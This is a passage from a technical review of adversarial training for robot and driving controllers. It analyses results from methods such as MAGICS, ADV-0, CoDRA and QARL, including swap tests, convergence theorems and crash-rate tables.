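They also measured the largest tug that a safety controller could withstand after adversarial training and after training on random disturbances. The adversarially trained controller withstood 100 to 150 newtons, depending on the direction, and the other withstood 43 to 72. Random draws rarely produce a dangerous tug because a force and its location take six numbers to describe. If a dangerous tug needed each number to fall in the worst tenth of its range, a random draw would produce one once in a million attempts. But a simple controller that held a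 fixed low stance withstood 140 to 174 newtons, so resistance to tugs alone does not show the value of a learned controller, which also has to get the robot into such a stance.

The simulated results were much worse. The researchers froze each system, trained a new adversary against it, and tested every system against every adversary in 1,000 runs. The table gives the percentage of runs without a fall.

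| System tested | Adversary trained against the simulated-match filter | Adversary trained against the critic filter | Adversary trained against the safety controller | Random disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated-match filter | 3 | 45 | 42 | 84 |
| Critic filter | 10 | 44 | 37 | 86 |
| Safety controller alone | 17 | 44 | 37 | 88 |

The simulated-match filter was safe in 84 percent of runs with random disturbances but in only 3 percent against an adversary trained to beat it, so a test with only random disturbances would have overstated its safety. The filter also did worse against this adversary than the safety controller alone, possibly because the adversary learned attacks that the simulated match did not predict.

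The table also shows a weakness of the fresh-adversary test. The critic filter stayed safe in 44 percent of runs against the adversary trained to attack it, but in only 10 percent against the adversary trained to attack the other filter. The first adversary had therefore not found the worst attack on the critic filter. Testing each system only against its own adversary would have ranked the systems in the wrong order and made the critic filter look far safer than it was.

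Nguyen and colleagues conclude that their filter should not be relied on alone in a system where failure would be catastrophic. In hardware tests, it handled some conditions outside its training, but simulations showed serious weaknesses under pushes. These results are consistent, because people pulling a rope do not search for the most harmful force.

Later work changes the definition of a safe outcome or of a permitted disturbance. *Winning a Won Game* (2026) requires a Go2 robot to stay safe after reaching its target as well as on the way there. This matters when the robot has to jump a 25-centimetre gap, since it can reach the far side and then fall on landing. In simulations where a trained adversary pushed the robot with up to 30 newtons of force, a safety filter with this requirement succeeded more often than filters without it. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making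 in World Models* (2026) notes that earlier methods learn the adversary but require the designer to specify which disturbances are allowed. It extends the approach to systems whose physics and disturbances are hard to specify.

### Anticipating how the other players will respond

Storing old opponents does not ensure that training will converge. *MAGICS* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024; not the Wang who attacked KataGo) argues that naive joint training of the controller and the adversary can oscillate severely and fail to converge. Its method changes how fast the adversary learns and how the critic updates its weights.

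The effect of the learning rates shows up in a small game. Suppose the controller has one weight, $\theta$, the adversary has one weight, $\psi$, and the controller's reward is

$$J=2\theta^2+4\theta\psi+\psi^2 .$$

The adversary's best response is $\psi=-2\theta$, which leaves a reward of $-2\theta^2$, so the controller should choose $\theta=0$. If both step at the same time by 0.01 times their slopes, they spiral away from this equilibrium, and their distance from it grows by about 1 percent per step on average. If the adversary learns four times as fast, they spiral towards it, and the distance shrinks by about 2 percent per step.

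MAGICS uses a faster adversary of this kind, and its critic also accounts for how the controller and the adversary will react. This setup is a Stackelberg game, in which a leader (here the critic) moves first and the followers (the controller and the adversary) respond.

An invented example shows why anticipation matters. Suppose the critic has one weight, $\omega$, and an error of $(\omega+\theta-3)^2$, and the controller always settles at $\theta=-2\omega$. At $\omega=1$ the error is 16. With $\theta$ held fixed, the slope is −8, so an ordinary critic raises $\omega$. But if it moves to 1.1, the controller moves to −2.2 and the error grows to 16.8. A leader includes the response in its slope:

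$$\frac{dL}{d\omega}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial\omega}+\frac{d\theta}{d\omega}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta}=-8+(-2)(-8)=8 .$$

It therefore lowers $\omega$, and the error reaches zero at $\omega=-3$. MAGICS adds a similar term for the adversary's response.

The same correction would help the controller little if the adversary were always at its best response. Small changes in the adversary's weights would then not affect the reward, so the controller's extra term would be zero. The critic is trained for a different goal, accurate prediction, so its extra term does not vanish for this reason.

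Calculating the responses requires second derivatives for entire networks. With soft actor-critic, each gradient step took about 10.5 times as much computation as an ordinary one when the calculation was exact, and 1.8 times as much with an approximation.

### What the convergence theorem covers

Wang and colleagues prove that MAGICS converges with probability one to a local equilibrium, under several conditions:

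- All three networks must start close enough to that equilibrium.
- The adversary must learn faster than the controller by a sufficiently large factor.
- The critic's learning rate must shrink faster than the controller's.
- The gradients must change smoothly, and their sampling errors must average to zero.

They prove the same result for the safety version, which trains on the discounted Isaacs equation. The proof does not specify how close the starting point has to be. The time-saving approximation may also violate the last condition, because its errors do not necessarily average to zero.

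The equilibrium must also be strict, meaning that any small change in the adversary's weights makes its attack less effective. This excludes the payoff $xy$, where the players circle the equilibrium, because at $x=0$ every choice of $y$ does equally well.

Even a strict local equilibrium rules out only better attacks close to the adversary's current strategy, so a very different attack may still defeat the controller. The theorem therefore concerns whether training converges, and experiments are needed to measure how robust the resulting controller is.

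### Measured robustness of MAGICS

Wang and colleagues compared MAGICS with ordinary joint training and with a version that had the faster adversary but not the anticipating critic. They tested every controller against every adversary, which is a swap test.

When trained with advantage actor-critic, a simpler learning algorithm, the MAGICS controller for a pendulum won 79 percent of its games against its own adversary, 75 percent against the adversary from ordinary training, and 67 percent against the one from the partial version. Its score against its own adversary overstated its worst result by at least 11 percentage points. MAGICS still did better against all three adversaries than the ordinary controller, which won between 53 and 60 percent.

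The researchers also infer that MAGICS produces a stronger adversary, but the pendulum results do not support this. The ordinary controller won 60 percent of its games against the MAGICS adversary and 53 percent against its own adversary.

On HalfCheetah, the MAGICS controller scored about 970 to 1120, depending on the adversary, while the ordinary controller scored 340 to 410. The partial version scored only 290 to 330, so making the adversary faster was not enough. The anticipating critic appears to account for the improvement in this experiment. The MAGICS controller could also roll the robot back onto its feet when another adversary tipped it over.

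The gains were smaller with soft actor-critic, the algorithm used in ISAACS. On HalfCheetah, the reward rose by 43 to 53 percent over ordinary training. On the pendulum, the win rate rose by at most 5 percentage points. The partial version did slightly better than MAGICS against one adversary there.

None of these comparisons included a new adversary trained from scratch against the finished MAGICS controller. Given the results for the simulated-match filter, the controller could well score much lower in such a test.

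The researchers trained safety filters for a Go2 robot with MAGICS and with ISAACS, using 1.5 million training steps and tugs of up to 50 newtons for each method. A person then pulled the physical robot from different directions. With MAGICS, it stayed up for 25 seconds under tugs that peaked above 120 newtons, but with ISAACS it fell under weaker tugs. Nguyen's simulated-match filter, also trained with ISAACS, had withstood a 215-newton tug on the same model of robot. The direction and timing of the tugs, or the type of filter, may therefore matter as much as the training method.

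### Safety as a budget

Another branch of safe reinforcement learning keeps reward and safety cost separate. The controller tries to earn as much reward as possible while its expected total cost stays below a limit $\kappa$:

$$\max_\pi\ V_r(\pi)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad V_c(\pi)\le\kappa .$$

Here $V_r$ is the expected reward and $V_c$ is the expected cost, such as the number of steps spent outside a safe area. This constrained form limits the cost averaged over runs, so it allows occasional violations, whereas the safety value depends on the worst moment of a run.

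*On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) shows why such controllers are fragile. If exceeding the limit on expected cost would bring more reward, the best permitted policy has an expected cost equal to the limit, so any attack that raises that cost breaks the limit. The proof allows policies that switch between modes.

One attack falsifies the sensor readings so that the controller earns more reward. An optimal controller already earns the most reward possible within the cost limit, so an attack that raises its reward must also break the limit. This attack is hard to notice because the robot appears to perform its task unusually well. A second attack falsifies the readings to raise the cost directly.

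The researchers tested cars, drones and four-legged robots on two tasks. In Run, the robot earns reward for speed but incurs costs if it goes too fast or crosses a boundary. In Circle, it earns reward for following a circle that extends beyond the permitted area. Without an attack, the ordinary controllers had average costs between 0 and 4.6. The table gives costs under attack, and bold marks the kind of attack used in training.

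| Task | Ordinary, cost attack | Ordinary, reward attack | Trained on cost attack, cost attack | Trained on cost attack, reward attack | Trained on reward attack, cost attack | Trained on reward attack, reward attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, Run | 184.0 | 184.1 | **0.0** | 0.0 | 0.0 | **0.0** |
| Drone, Run | 79.0 | 78.8 | **3.0** | 13.5 | 3.6 | **6.6** |
| Ant, Run | 65.6 | 120.7 | **2.2** | 5.3 | 1.0 | **1.6** |
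| Car, Circle | 38.6 | 89.2 | **1.4** | 9.0 | 2.2 | **1.7** |
| Drone, Circle | 24.1 | 20.0 | **0.9** | 11.2 | 6.8 | **2.4** |
| Ant, Circle | 67.4 | 80.6 | **1.9** | 9.0 | 5.7 | **3.0** |

On the car's Run task, the reward attack raised the cost from 0.2 to 184 while the reward rose from 561 to 625, so anyone monitoring only the reward would have seen an improvement.

Adversarial training greatly reduced the costs, even under an attack the controller had not been trained on. In the Circle tasks, though, each controller still did better against the attack it was trained on than against the other. On the drone's Circle task, the cost for the controller trained on the cost attack rose from 0.9 to 11.2 under the other attack. The costs varied widely between runs, but the pattern held for all three robots.

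In theory, a controller that stays within its limit under the most costly attack is safe under every attack of the same size. But the calculated cost attack was not always the most costly one. In several cases in the table, the reward attack caused a higher cost, although it is not designed to do so. Liu and colleagues calculate both attacks by gradient search through learned critics, so either search can miss worse readings.

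Training on weaker attacks gave little protection against stronger ones. One method adapted the smoothness penalty to this setting. On Ant's Run task, a controller trained this way had a cost of 1.0 under a refined version of the attack used in training, but 122.7 under the reward attack. The ordinary controller had a cost of 120.7 under the reward attack, so the defence did not help against it.

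The more robust controllers also earned less reward. On the drone's Circle task, they earned about half as much as the ordinary controller when there was no attack. Some loss is expected if the ordinary controller operates right at the safety limit, because a controller needs room for error to stay safe when its sensors are wrong.

Another way to separate safety from reward is to train for safety first. For robots that compete with each other, *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses MAGICS to train a safety filter, independently of the task, against an opponent that drives the robot towards failure. The robots then compete with these filters in place, for example in a touchdown game with 62 observed values and 12 command values. Task opponents therefore don't all need to be dangerous enough for the robots to learn safety from them, but the filter still depends on how well MAGICS has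 approximated the worst opponent.

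## Driving policies tested against unfamiliar traffic

In driving tests, the controller is a driving policy and the adversary controls the other vehicles. An adversary free to ram the car could always cause a crash, so researchers look for dangerous but plausible traffic. The limits of plausible driving define the disturbance class, as the force limit does for a walking robot.

### Limits that keep crashes avoidable

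In *ARC*, Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden (2021) set the adversary's limits by hand. On a highway, their policy follows a car driven by the adversary. That car may drive at 12 to 30 metres per second, accelerate at up to 2 metres per second squared and brake at up to 6. The researchers chose these limits so that the policy can avoid every collision.

A rough calculation supports this choice. On the most slippery road they used, the follower can brake at only about 3.9 metres per second squared. Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second, with the follower two seconds behind, as the policy normally keeps it. That is a gap of 60 metres. If the lead car brakes as hard as it can to its minimum speed of 12 metres per second and the follower brakes at once, the gap shrinks by about 14 metres.

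Newer methods use recordings of real driving to limit what the adversary can do. A traffic generator, a neural network trained on these recordings, proposes paths that another car might plausibly take, and the adversary has to stay close to paths to which the generator assigns high probability. This makes the adversary considerably weaker. In *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving*, attacks of this kind made a trained policy crash in 41 percent of runs, compared with 70 percent for a hand-written attacker that bends a car's path to intercept the policy's car.

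Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *From Attacks to Curricula*, point out that another driver's reasonable manoeuvre may leave the policy's car in a position where every action ends in a crash. The policy then can't learn which action is better and tends to become over-cautious. They call a scene solvable if at least one policy can get through it safely.

Nobody can try every policy to prove a scene unsolvable, so researchers used a rule-based expert driver as a stand-in and trained the generator to prefer scenes that the expert survives. The number of unsolvable scenes fell from over 600 to about 20, and the attacks stayed about as varied. The count depends on the expert, because a better driver might survive some of the scenes that the generator learned to leave out. Policies trained on the remaining scenes had fewer collisions in both ordinary and adversarial traffic.

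### Training behind many lead cars

Kuutti and colleagues started with a policy trained to imitate a simulated expert driver. They then trained it against adversaries that earned more reward the closer the policy's car came to theirs. They added a penalty for pedal commands that differed from the original policy's, so that training would not erase its ordinary driving ability. They also used up to 50 adversaries, each in its own copy of the simulation, to keep the policy from specialising in one opponent.

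They then froze each policy and trained five new adversaries against it for 2500 runs each. The table gives the average number of collisions per new adversary, along with results from ordinary traffic.

| Training | Collisions with a new adversary | Collisions in ordinary traffic | Average time gap in ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy, no adversary | 800 | 0 | 2.0 s |
| One frozen adversary, no penalty | 0 | 0 | 21.1 s |
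| One frozen adversary | 2490 | 55 | 3.3 s |
| One learning adversary | 1150 | 0 | 2.0 s |
| 5 learning adversaries | 456 | 0 | 2.0 s |
| 10 learning adversaries | 224 | 0 | 2.0 s |
| 25 learning adversaries | 78 | 0 | 2.0 s |
| 50 learning adversaries | 320 | 0 | 2.0 s |

Training against one frozen adversary, with the penalty, produced a policy that crashed in almost every run against a new adversary. It also crashed in ordinary traffic, which the original policy had handled without a collision. When the single adversary kept learning, the policy no longer crashed in ordinary traffic, but it was still easier to attack than the original. Training with 25 adversaries cut collisions by 90 percent compared with the original policy.

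Policies trained against 50 adversaries did worse than those trained against 25. All policies trained for 2500 runs in total, so each of the 50 adversaries got only about 50 runs, which the researchers suspect was too few. Vinitsky and colleagues had offered a similar explanation for their hopping robot, which did best with far fewer adversaries.

The policy trained without the penalty never collided and would have come first in a ranking by collisions alone, but it avoided collisions only because it stayed an average of 585 metres behind the car in front.

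The counts also include runs in which the new adversaries were still learning. Against the policy trained with 25 adversaries, the first collision came after about 1150 of the 2500 runs on average. Longer training might have produced a more damaging adversary, so the total of 78 collisions may understate the worst case.

The penalty gives the policy a goal besides opposing the adversary, so the game is no longer purely zero-sum. In *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2019) had already tried a partly competitive game for driving and found that it led to more meaningful disturbances and better overall driving.

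### A traffic generator that tracks the policy's weaknesses

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* introduces ADV-0, a method that varies the attacks by continually retraining one traffic generator as the driving policy changes, rather than by running many adversaries. It uses nine-second scenes recorded on real roads and replayed in a simulator.

1. The generator proposes 32 paths for one nearby car.
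2. The program estimates how much reward the policy would earn against each path, by comparing the path with the policy's five most recent drives through the same scene.
3. The program picks one path at random, favouring harmful ones, and trains the policy against it.
4. At regular intervals, the program pairs up proposed paths and trains the generator to make the more harmful path of each pair more likely.

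Earlier methods usually rated a path by how likely it was to cause a collision. ADV-0 uses the policy's whole reward, so the adversary can also try to force the car off its route or make it stall at a junction.

In theory, the best adversary for a given policy $\pi$ chooses a path $Y$ with probability

$$\nu^*(Y)\ \propto\ p(Y)\,\exp\!\big(-J(\pi,Y)/\tau\big),$$

where $p(Y)$ is the path's probability under the original generator and $J(\pi,Y)$ is the policy's expected reward. The factor $p(Y)$ keeps the traffic plausible, and the temperature $\tau$ keeps it varied. With $\tau$ close to zero, the program always picked the most harmful path and the policy learned less well, probably because it was overwhelmed early on. With $\tau=5$, training resembled domain randomisation. A value of 0.1 worked best.

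Sampling alone can only choose among the paths that the generator proposes. As the policy improves, the paths that still defeat it become rare, so step 4 makes them more common. For a pair in which $Y^+$ is more harmful than $Y^-$, training lowers the loss

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\tau\left[\log\frac{g(Y^+)}{p(Y^+)}-\log\frac{g(Y^-)}{p(Y^-)}\right]\right),$$

where $g$ is the current generator and $\sigma$ is an increasing function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when $g$ makes the harmful path more likely, relative to the original generator, than the harmless one. Developers of language models use the same kind of preference training. It needs only the order of the two rewards, so nobody has to calculate slopes through the simulator.

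The pairs have to be renewed as the policy changes. The researchers tested this with TD3, one of the six learning algorithms in their study. Policies trained with renewed pairs crashed in 25.5 percent of test runs. When the researchers instead built the pairs once, from the untrained policy's weaknesses, and then froze the generator, the crash rate rose to 37.8 percent, above the 34.4 percent for policies trained on recorded traffic without any adversary. As with the frozen lead car, an adversary that stopped learning made the policy less safe, although policies trained with the frozen generator completed more of their route than those trained on recorded traffic.

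The reward estimate in step 2 is imperfect because the stored drives do not react to the new path. The researchers checked it by simulating 12,800 attacks in full. The estimate picked the most harmful of the 32 paths 61 percent of the time. Its choices left the policy with an average reward of 29.9, compared with 27.6 for the worst paths. The training adversary is therefore somewhat weaker than the best response, even among the paths it considers.

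### The bound on performance in real traffic

The paper proves a lower limit on the policy's reward in real traffic:

$$J(\pi,\text{real})\ \ge\ J(\pi,g)-\frac{\sqrt2\,\gamma\,V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\mathbb E\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(g\,\|\,p)\big]}.$$

Here $J(\pi,g)$ is the reward in adversarial traffic, $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible total reward, and $\gamma$ is the weight on later rewards. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the adversarial generator has moved from the original. The idea is that good driving in adversarial traffic carries over to real traffic if the two kinds of traffic are similar enough.

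The proof assumes that the original generator closely reproduces real traffic. The researchers acknowledge that this is a strong assumption, and it is least likely to hold for the rare events that matter most here. They intend the bound to cover those rare events that are plausible under the generator. But the proof substitutes the generator for real traffic and has no term for any difference between them. A set of unusual and dangerous scenes would differ from the generator's typical output, so the bound would need a second penalty for that difference.

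The penalty is also very large with the values used in the experiments. With $\gamma=0.99$, the factor in front of the square root is about $140\,V_{\max}$. The paper reports a drift of 0.27 between the generators in a long training run. If that figure is the divergence in the formula, the penalty is about $73\,V_{\max}$. No policy's reward can fall below $-V_{\max}$, so a bound with a penalty this large adds no information. The divergence would have to be below about 0.0002 for the bound to be informative. The formula explains why the adversary should stay close to normal traffic, but the evidence that ADV-0 makes driving safer has to come from tests.

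According to a separate theorem, training converges to a unique equilibrium if both players make exact updates in an idealised version of the game. The actual program does not meet those conditions because it uses estimated rewards and a limited number of proposed paths.

### Five kinds of training in five kinds of traffic

The paper's main experiment extends the swap test from individual adversaries to whole training methods. The researchers trained policies on 400 recorded scenes and tested them on 100 others. The test used five kinds of traffic, which were the unaltered recordings and adversaries from four sources. Three of these sources also served as training methods: ADV-0, the hand-written attacker, and CAT, which picks likely collisions from the generator's proposals but never retrains the generator. The fourth source, SAGE, is a generator trained to balance harm and realism, and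 it appeared only in the test.

The table gives the percentage of runs that ended in a crash, averaged over six learning algorithms with five random seeds each. The last row gives the average reward over all five kinds of traffic.

| Test traffic | Trained with ADV-0 | ADV-0 without preference step | CAT | Hand-written attacker | Recordings only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings | 15.9 | 16.7 | 18.3 | 20.1 | 20.9 |
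| ADV-0 | 28.9 | 31.7 | 33.2 | 33.1 | 37.4 |
| CAT | 27.1 | 29.9 | 31.3 | 31.1 | 36.8 |
| SAGE | 26.3 | 27.0 | 30.7 | 31.2 | 33.9 |
| Hand-written attacker | 21.7 | 23.9 | 26.1 | 27.9 | 31.0 |
| Average crash rate | 24.0 | 25.8 | 27.9 | 28.7 | 32.0 |
| Average reward | 46.1 | 42.7 | 42.3 | 40.1 | 38.7 |

Policies trained with ADV-0 had the lowest crash rate in every row. Compared with training on recordings only, ADV-0 reduced crashes by 22 to 30 percent in each kind of traffic. The reduction was as large against CAT and the hand-written attacker as against ADV-0's own attacks, so the policies do not seem to have specialised in those attacks.

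The averages do not support the paper's further claim that the competing methods often did well against their own attacks and worse against unfamiliar ones. In CAT traffic, policies trained with CAT had a crash rate of 31.3 percent, slightly higher than the 31.1 percent for policies trained with the hand-written attacker. In the hand-written attacker's traffic, the CAT policies had the lower rate, at 26.1 percent compared with 27.9 percent. If the policies had specialised, each group should have crashed less than the other in its own traffic, but that happened with only one of the six learning algorithms. The experiment supports ADV-0 as a training method more strongly than it supports overfitting as the reason the other methods did worse.

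The preference step lowered the average crash rate by 1.8 percentage points. More than half of this reduction came from TD3, where the rate fell from 31.4 to 25.5 percent. With the other five algorithms, the rate fell by 0.2 to 1.8 points, often less than the variation between seeds. Reward increased more clearly, by 8 percent on average.

The ADV-0 traffic in the table comes from the generator without the preference step. Against the retrained generator, the reward of the full ADV-0 policies fell 2.5 percent, from 44.6 to 43.5, while the reward of policies trained without the preference step fell 4.9 percent. Both losses are small compared with those in the sensor experiments, but the realism limit also leaves this adversary fewer new attacks to find.

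The researchers also trained policies for different lengths of time and compared their performance on training and test scenes. The gap was smaller when training included the preference step. They did not vary how far the adversary could depart from normal traffic, so this comparison does not measure robustness to stronger attacks.

### Racing against past opponents

*DiffFP* trains racing policies with fictitious play, drawing opponents from a pool of all earlier ones.

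*DiffFP* also changes the type of network to a diffusion policy, which starts from random noise and refines it into an action over several steps. When a car could overtake on the left or the right, such a policy can choose either side without averaging the two. A network that adds noise to one preferred action is at a disadvantage here, because the action in between leads into the car ahead.

In races with three to five additional cars that were absent from training, the *DiffFP* policy crashed in 4 of 20 runs and a competing policy in 11 of 20. If both were equally safe, a difference this large would occur by chance about 5 percent of the time. The competing policy was also trained with fictitious play, so the result is evidence for *DiffFP*'s new way of learning and representing the policy. It does not measure how much the pool of past opponents helped, which would require a comparison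 with training against only the latest opponent.

A second experiment used a simple game in which two players try to reach a target without revealing it to an opponent. The *DiffFP* players won 75 to 79 of 100 games against opponents trained with other algorithms, and those opponents won 10 to 12. An opponent trained with the population method of Czempin and Gleave won 90 percent more often than the same type of opponent trained without it. The *DiffFP* players were therefore easier to beat than the results against the first set of opponents suggested.

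The racing experiments also show a problem with measuring exploitability. Policies trained with TD3 appeared to converge to low exploitability, but their cars drove in loops without advancing along the track. A new opponent that learned equally badly would not have revealed the policies' weakness.

Racing opponents earn reward for gaining ground, and nothing requires them to drive like people on a public road. *DiffFP* notes that its method cannot control how aggressively the cars race. A policy that handles such opponents well might still be unsuitable for a road where most drivers cooperate.

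### How unfamiliar was the test traffic?

All of these results come from simulation, and the test adversaries in the ADV-0 experiment are closely related to the training adversaries. ADV-0 and CAT both select from the outputs of the same pretrained generator, and SAGE builds on a similar one. If that generator never produces a kind of dangerous manoeuvre, neither training nor testing will include it.

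The hand-written attacker is the exception, but the cross-test may have used a mild version of it. It caused crashes in 38 percent of the cross-test's runs against policies trained with PPO on recordings, compared with 70 percent against a similar policy in the paper's separate test of attack strength. The other attackers' success rates barely differed between the two tests.

Recorded emergencies provide a more independent test, because no attacker designed them. The ADV-0 study searched 500 further scenes for near-collisions, hard braking and unusual manoeuvres, then replayed these scenes with other cars that could react to the policy's car. The ADV-0 policies spent 34 percent of the time in situations where only very hard braking, above 6 metres per second squared, would have prevented a crash, compared with 45 percent for CAT, 49 percent for the hand-written attacker and 70 percent for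 training on recordings alone. ADV-0 also had the fewest near misses, but that count is harder to interpret because it excludes runs that ended in a crash, and the results do not list crashes separately.

Changing the simulator as well as the traffic gives less consistent results. *CriticalScenes* (2026) trained two existing driving systems on generated dangerous scenes and then tested them in a different environment. The collision rate fell from 57.0 to 28.2 percent for one system but only from 66.7 to 65.2 percent for the other, whose frontal and side collisions became slightly more common.

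In the successful cases, adversarial training did little harm to driving in ordinary traffic. The best policy of Kuutti and colleagues kept the same two-second gap as before. On unaltered recordings, the ADV-0 policies crashed less than policies trained only on recordings, and completed 74 percent of the route instead of 69 percent. There were only 400 training scenes, so the altered traffic may have helped simply by adding variety. Two existing route planners retrained with ADV-0 also crashed less, but strayed further from the target speed.

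Even so, the ADV-0 policies crashed in 16 percent of the unaltered test scenes, each only nine seconds long. The simulator may have caused some of these crashes, since a replayed car follows its recorded path even when a human driver would have braked. But a policy with this crash rate is far from ready for a real road, and robustness gains measured on it may not carry over to a policy that already drives well.

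## Adversaries whose strength is limited during training

A single adversary can also become so strong that it defeats the controller too often for the controller to learn much. The adversary usually has the easier task. Zhai and colleagues give the example of an inverted double pendulum, in which a cart balances two poles joined end to end. The controller must make precise corrections to keep the poles up, while the adversary can easily bring them down with a push.

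Zhai and colleagues trained RARL controllers with different limits on the adversary's force, then tested them with changed masses. On the single and double pendulums, the controllers became much less robust once the limit exceeded a certain value. On HalfCheetah, which is hard to destabilise, the limit made no significant difference. On Hopper, the results fluctuated.

The dissipation constraint used by Zhai and colleagues, the penalty derived from H-infinity control, let the pendulum controllers cope with stronger adversaries in training. In the main experiment, its advantage on the double pendulum was small. It kept failures below 2 percent for an average of 44 of 100 mass combinations, compared with 41 for RARL and 36 for training without an adversary. Domain randomisation averaged only 33, although its controllers had trained on the masses used in the test. Zhai and colleagues suggest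 that the random masses sometimes produced a top-heavy pendulum that was too hard to balance, which would mean that training conditions can overwhelm a controller even without an adversary.

Wu and colleagues plotted the walker's state at 50,000 randomly chosen steps of training against an overpowering adversary. At many of these steps, the robot's torso is low and tilted, and the robot is hardly moving. A controller trained on such data gets little practice at running.

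### Two failures with similar training curves

A controller that is overpowered by its adversary never learns the task properly, while an overfitted controller learns it but relies on patterns in the adversary's behavior. These two failures can be hard to tell apart on a training curve, which plots reward over the course of training.

If the reward drops from 300 to 50, the adversary may have found a push that no controller could withstand, or it may have changed its pattern and the controller, having specialised in the old one, has not yet adapted. A later recovery is just as ambiguous, because the controller may have become more robust or specialised again, or the adversary may have got worse.

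Testing the frozen controller with no adversary and then against a new one helps to separate these cases. A controller that its adversary overpowered in training usually does badly even with the adversary switched off. An overfitted one can do well alone and against its training adversary, but fails against a new one. The experimenter should also look at the controller's behaviour. Extreme caution can produce a good score, as it did for the driving policy that stayed 585 metres behind the car in front and never crashed.

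It also helps to plot the adversary's strength next to the reward, as Reddi and colleagues do for a hopping robot. A rising reward is more encouraging if the adversary was getting stronger at the same time.

### Measuring cost per unit of disturbance

*Taming the Adversary* changes what the adversary earns. Its method, cost-to-disturbance ratio adversarial training (CoDRA), divides the total cost by the total squared size of the disturbance:

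$$\frac{J_1}{J_2}=\frac{\mathbb E\big[\sum_k\gamma^k c_k\big]}{\mathbb E\big[\sum_k\gamma^k\|w_k\|^2\big]}.$$

Here $c_k$ is the cost at step $k$, $w_k$ is the disturbance and $\gamma$ is the weight on later steps. The controller is trained to lower the ratio and the adversary is trained to raise it. Making every disturbance 10 percent larger raises the denominator by 21 percent, so it raises the ratio only if the cost rises by more than 21 percent.

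In a linear system that starts at rest, doubling the disturbance quadruples both the squared disturbance and a quadratic cost, so their ratio depends only on the disturbance's pattern. The same is true in H-infinity control, but CoDRA lacks that method's guarantee.

The training loop works as follows:

1. The controller and the adversary both act, with some random noise added for exploration. The program stores the result.
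2. One critic learns to predict the future cost, and a second learns to predict the future squared disturbance.
3. The controller's weights move to lower the predicted cost.
4. The adversary's weights move to raise the cost in relative terms by more than the squared disturbance.
5. The loop repeats at the next time step.

The controller's update ignores the second critic, so the ratio affects the controller only through the disturbances it meets.

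In steps 3 and 4, the program divides each slope by the average prediction plus 1, to avoid dividing by nearly zero. The adversary in effect maximises $(1+J_1)/(1+J_2)$. For example, suppose the cost is 3 without a disturbance, and a push of size $s$ adds $3s^2$ to the cost and $s^2$ to the squared disturbance. The ratio is 4 without a push, 3.5 at $s=1$ and 3.2 at $s=2$, so the adversary does best by not pushing.

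Suppose that any push of size 2 or more topples the pendulum, which adds 10 to the cost. The score is then 5.2 at $s=2$ and 4.1 at $s=3$, so the best attack is just strong enough to topple the pendulum. An ordinary adversary would keep increasing its force, because the cost itself rises from 25 at $s=2$ to 40 at $s=3$.

### Better balancing, but not always a smaller gap

*Taming the Adversary* compares CoDRA with six other methods on two pendulums, with 20 seeds per method. The tests replaced the learned adversaries with either a constant sideways force or changed masses. The table gives the average cost on the double pendulum, where the adversary's limit in training was 5.

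| Constant force | CoDRA | Best competing method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | 0.91 (training with random forces) |
| 2 | 0.62 | 2.54 (training with random forces) |
| 4 | 2.63 | 5.13 (RARL) |
| 6 | 7.29 | 8.01 (RARL) |

At a force of 4, the pendulum fell in 8 percent of runs with CoDRA and in at least 54 percent of runs with each main competitor. At a force of 6, which is outside the disturbance class, it fell in 78 percent of runs with CoDRA, so little of the advantage remained.

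In the first row, the controller trained without disturbances faced the same conditions as in training, yet its cost was about 30 times CoDRA's. If every method had finished learning, this controller should have done at least as well as CoDRA. Much of CoDRA's lead must therefore come from learning to balance better within the 100,000 training steps.

The results with changed masses, which are outside the class, support this reading. CoDRA's average cost rose by 0.81 from its undisturbed level, compared with only 0.37 for training with random forces. CoDRA's average cost was still lower, at 0.89 compared with 1.28, but that difference could be due to chance.

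The comparison with RARL does not isolate the effect of the ratio either, because CoDRA updated both players at every step, whereas RARL trained them in alternating blocks of ten episodes.

On the single pendulum, CoDRA's undisturbed cost was 1.91, compared with 0.59 for RARL, and it did not clearly beat the best competitor in any test. *Taming the Adversary* suggests that regulating the adversary helps most where an unregulated one would do the most damage. As the invented example suggests, the ratio may instead have made the adversary too gentle, because falls carried no extra cost on the single pendulum. Measuring how hard the trained adversaries pushed would help decide between these explanations.

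### Starting with a random adversary

Reddi and colleagues limit the adversary's skill instead of its force. Their method, quantal adversarial reinforcement learning (QARL), starts with an adversary that pushes at random and gradually makes it more purposeful. In state $s$, the adversary ideally chooses push $b$ with probability

$$\nu(b\mid s)\ \propto\ \exp\!\big(-J(s,b)/\alpha\big),$$

where $J(s,b)$ is the reward the controller can still expect and $\alpha$ is a temperature, as in the driving method ADV-0. The program starts with a high temperature and lowers it as long as the controller's average reward stays above a set threshold.

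Reddi and colleagues tested QARL on 15 tasks with ten seeds each. Compared with ordinary training, QARL improved performance by 4.2 percent and the reward under changed physics by 48.7 percent, while RARL lowered performance by 5.7 percent and improved the reward under changed physics by 10.1 percent. They measured performance against a new adversary trained on each frozen controller, but they also describe the competing methods' losses as losses of nominal performance, so it is not entirely clear which condition the 4.2 percent figure describes.

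They also applied the same automatic schedule to the adversary's maximum force. This lowered performance by 14.7 percent and the reward under changed physics by 3.3 percent, which was worse than RARL on both measures. Early in training, the force schedule exposes the controller only to tiny pushes, whereas QARL's schedule exposes it to many kinds of push because the adversary acts randomly with its full force available. Some of QARL's advantage may therefore come from the variety of pushes rather than from the adversary's limited strength, as with populations of adversaries.

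In another experiment, a four-legged robot had to cross a windy part of a maze. The controller trained with RARL failed to reach the goal. The one trained with QARL learned to anchor one leg to the ground while moving the others, and it withstood winds four times as strong as those in training.

### Discouraging attacks that lead to a fall

RACER, the method of Wu and colleagues, adds two changes to QARL. The first is a risk term $R(s)$ in the adversary's reward:

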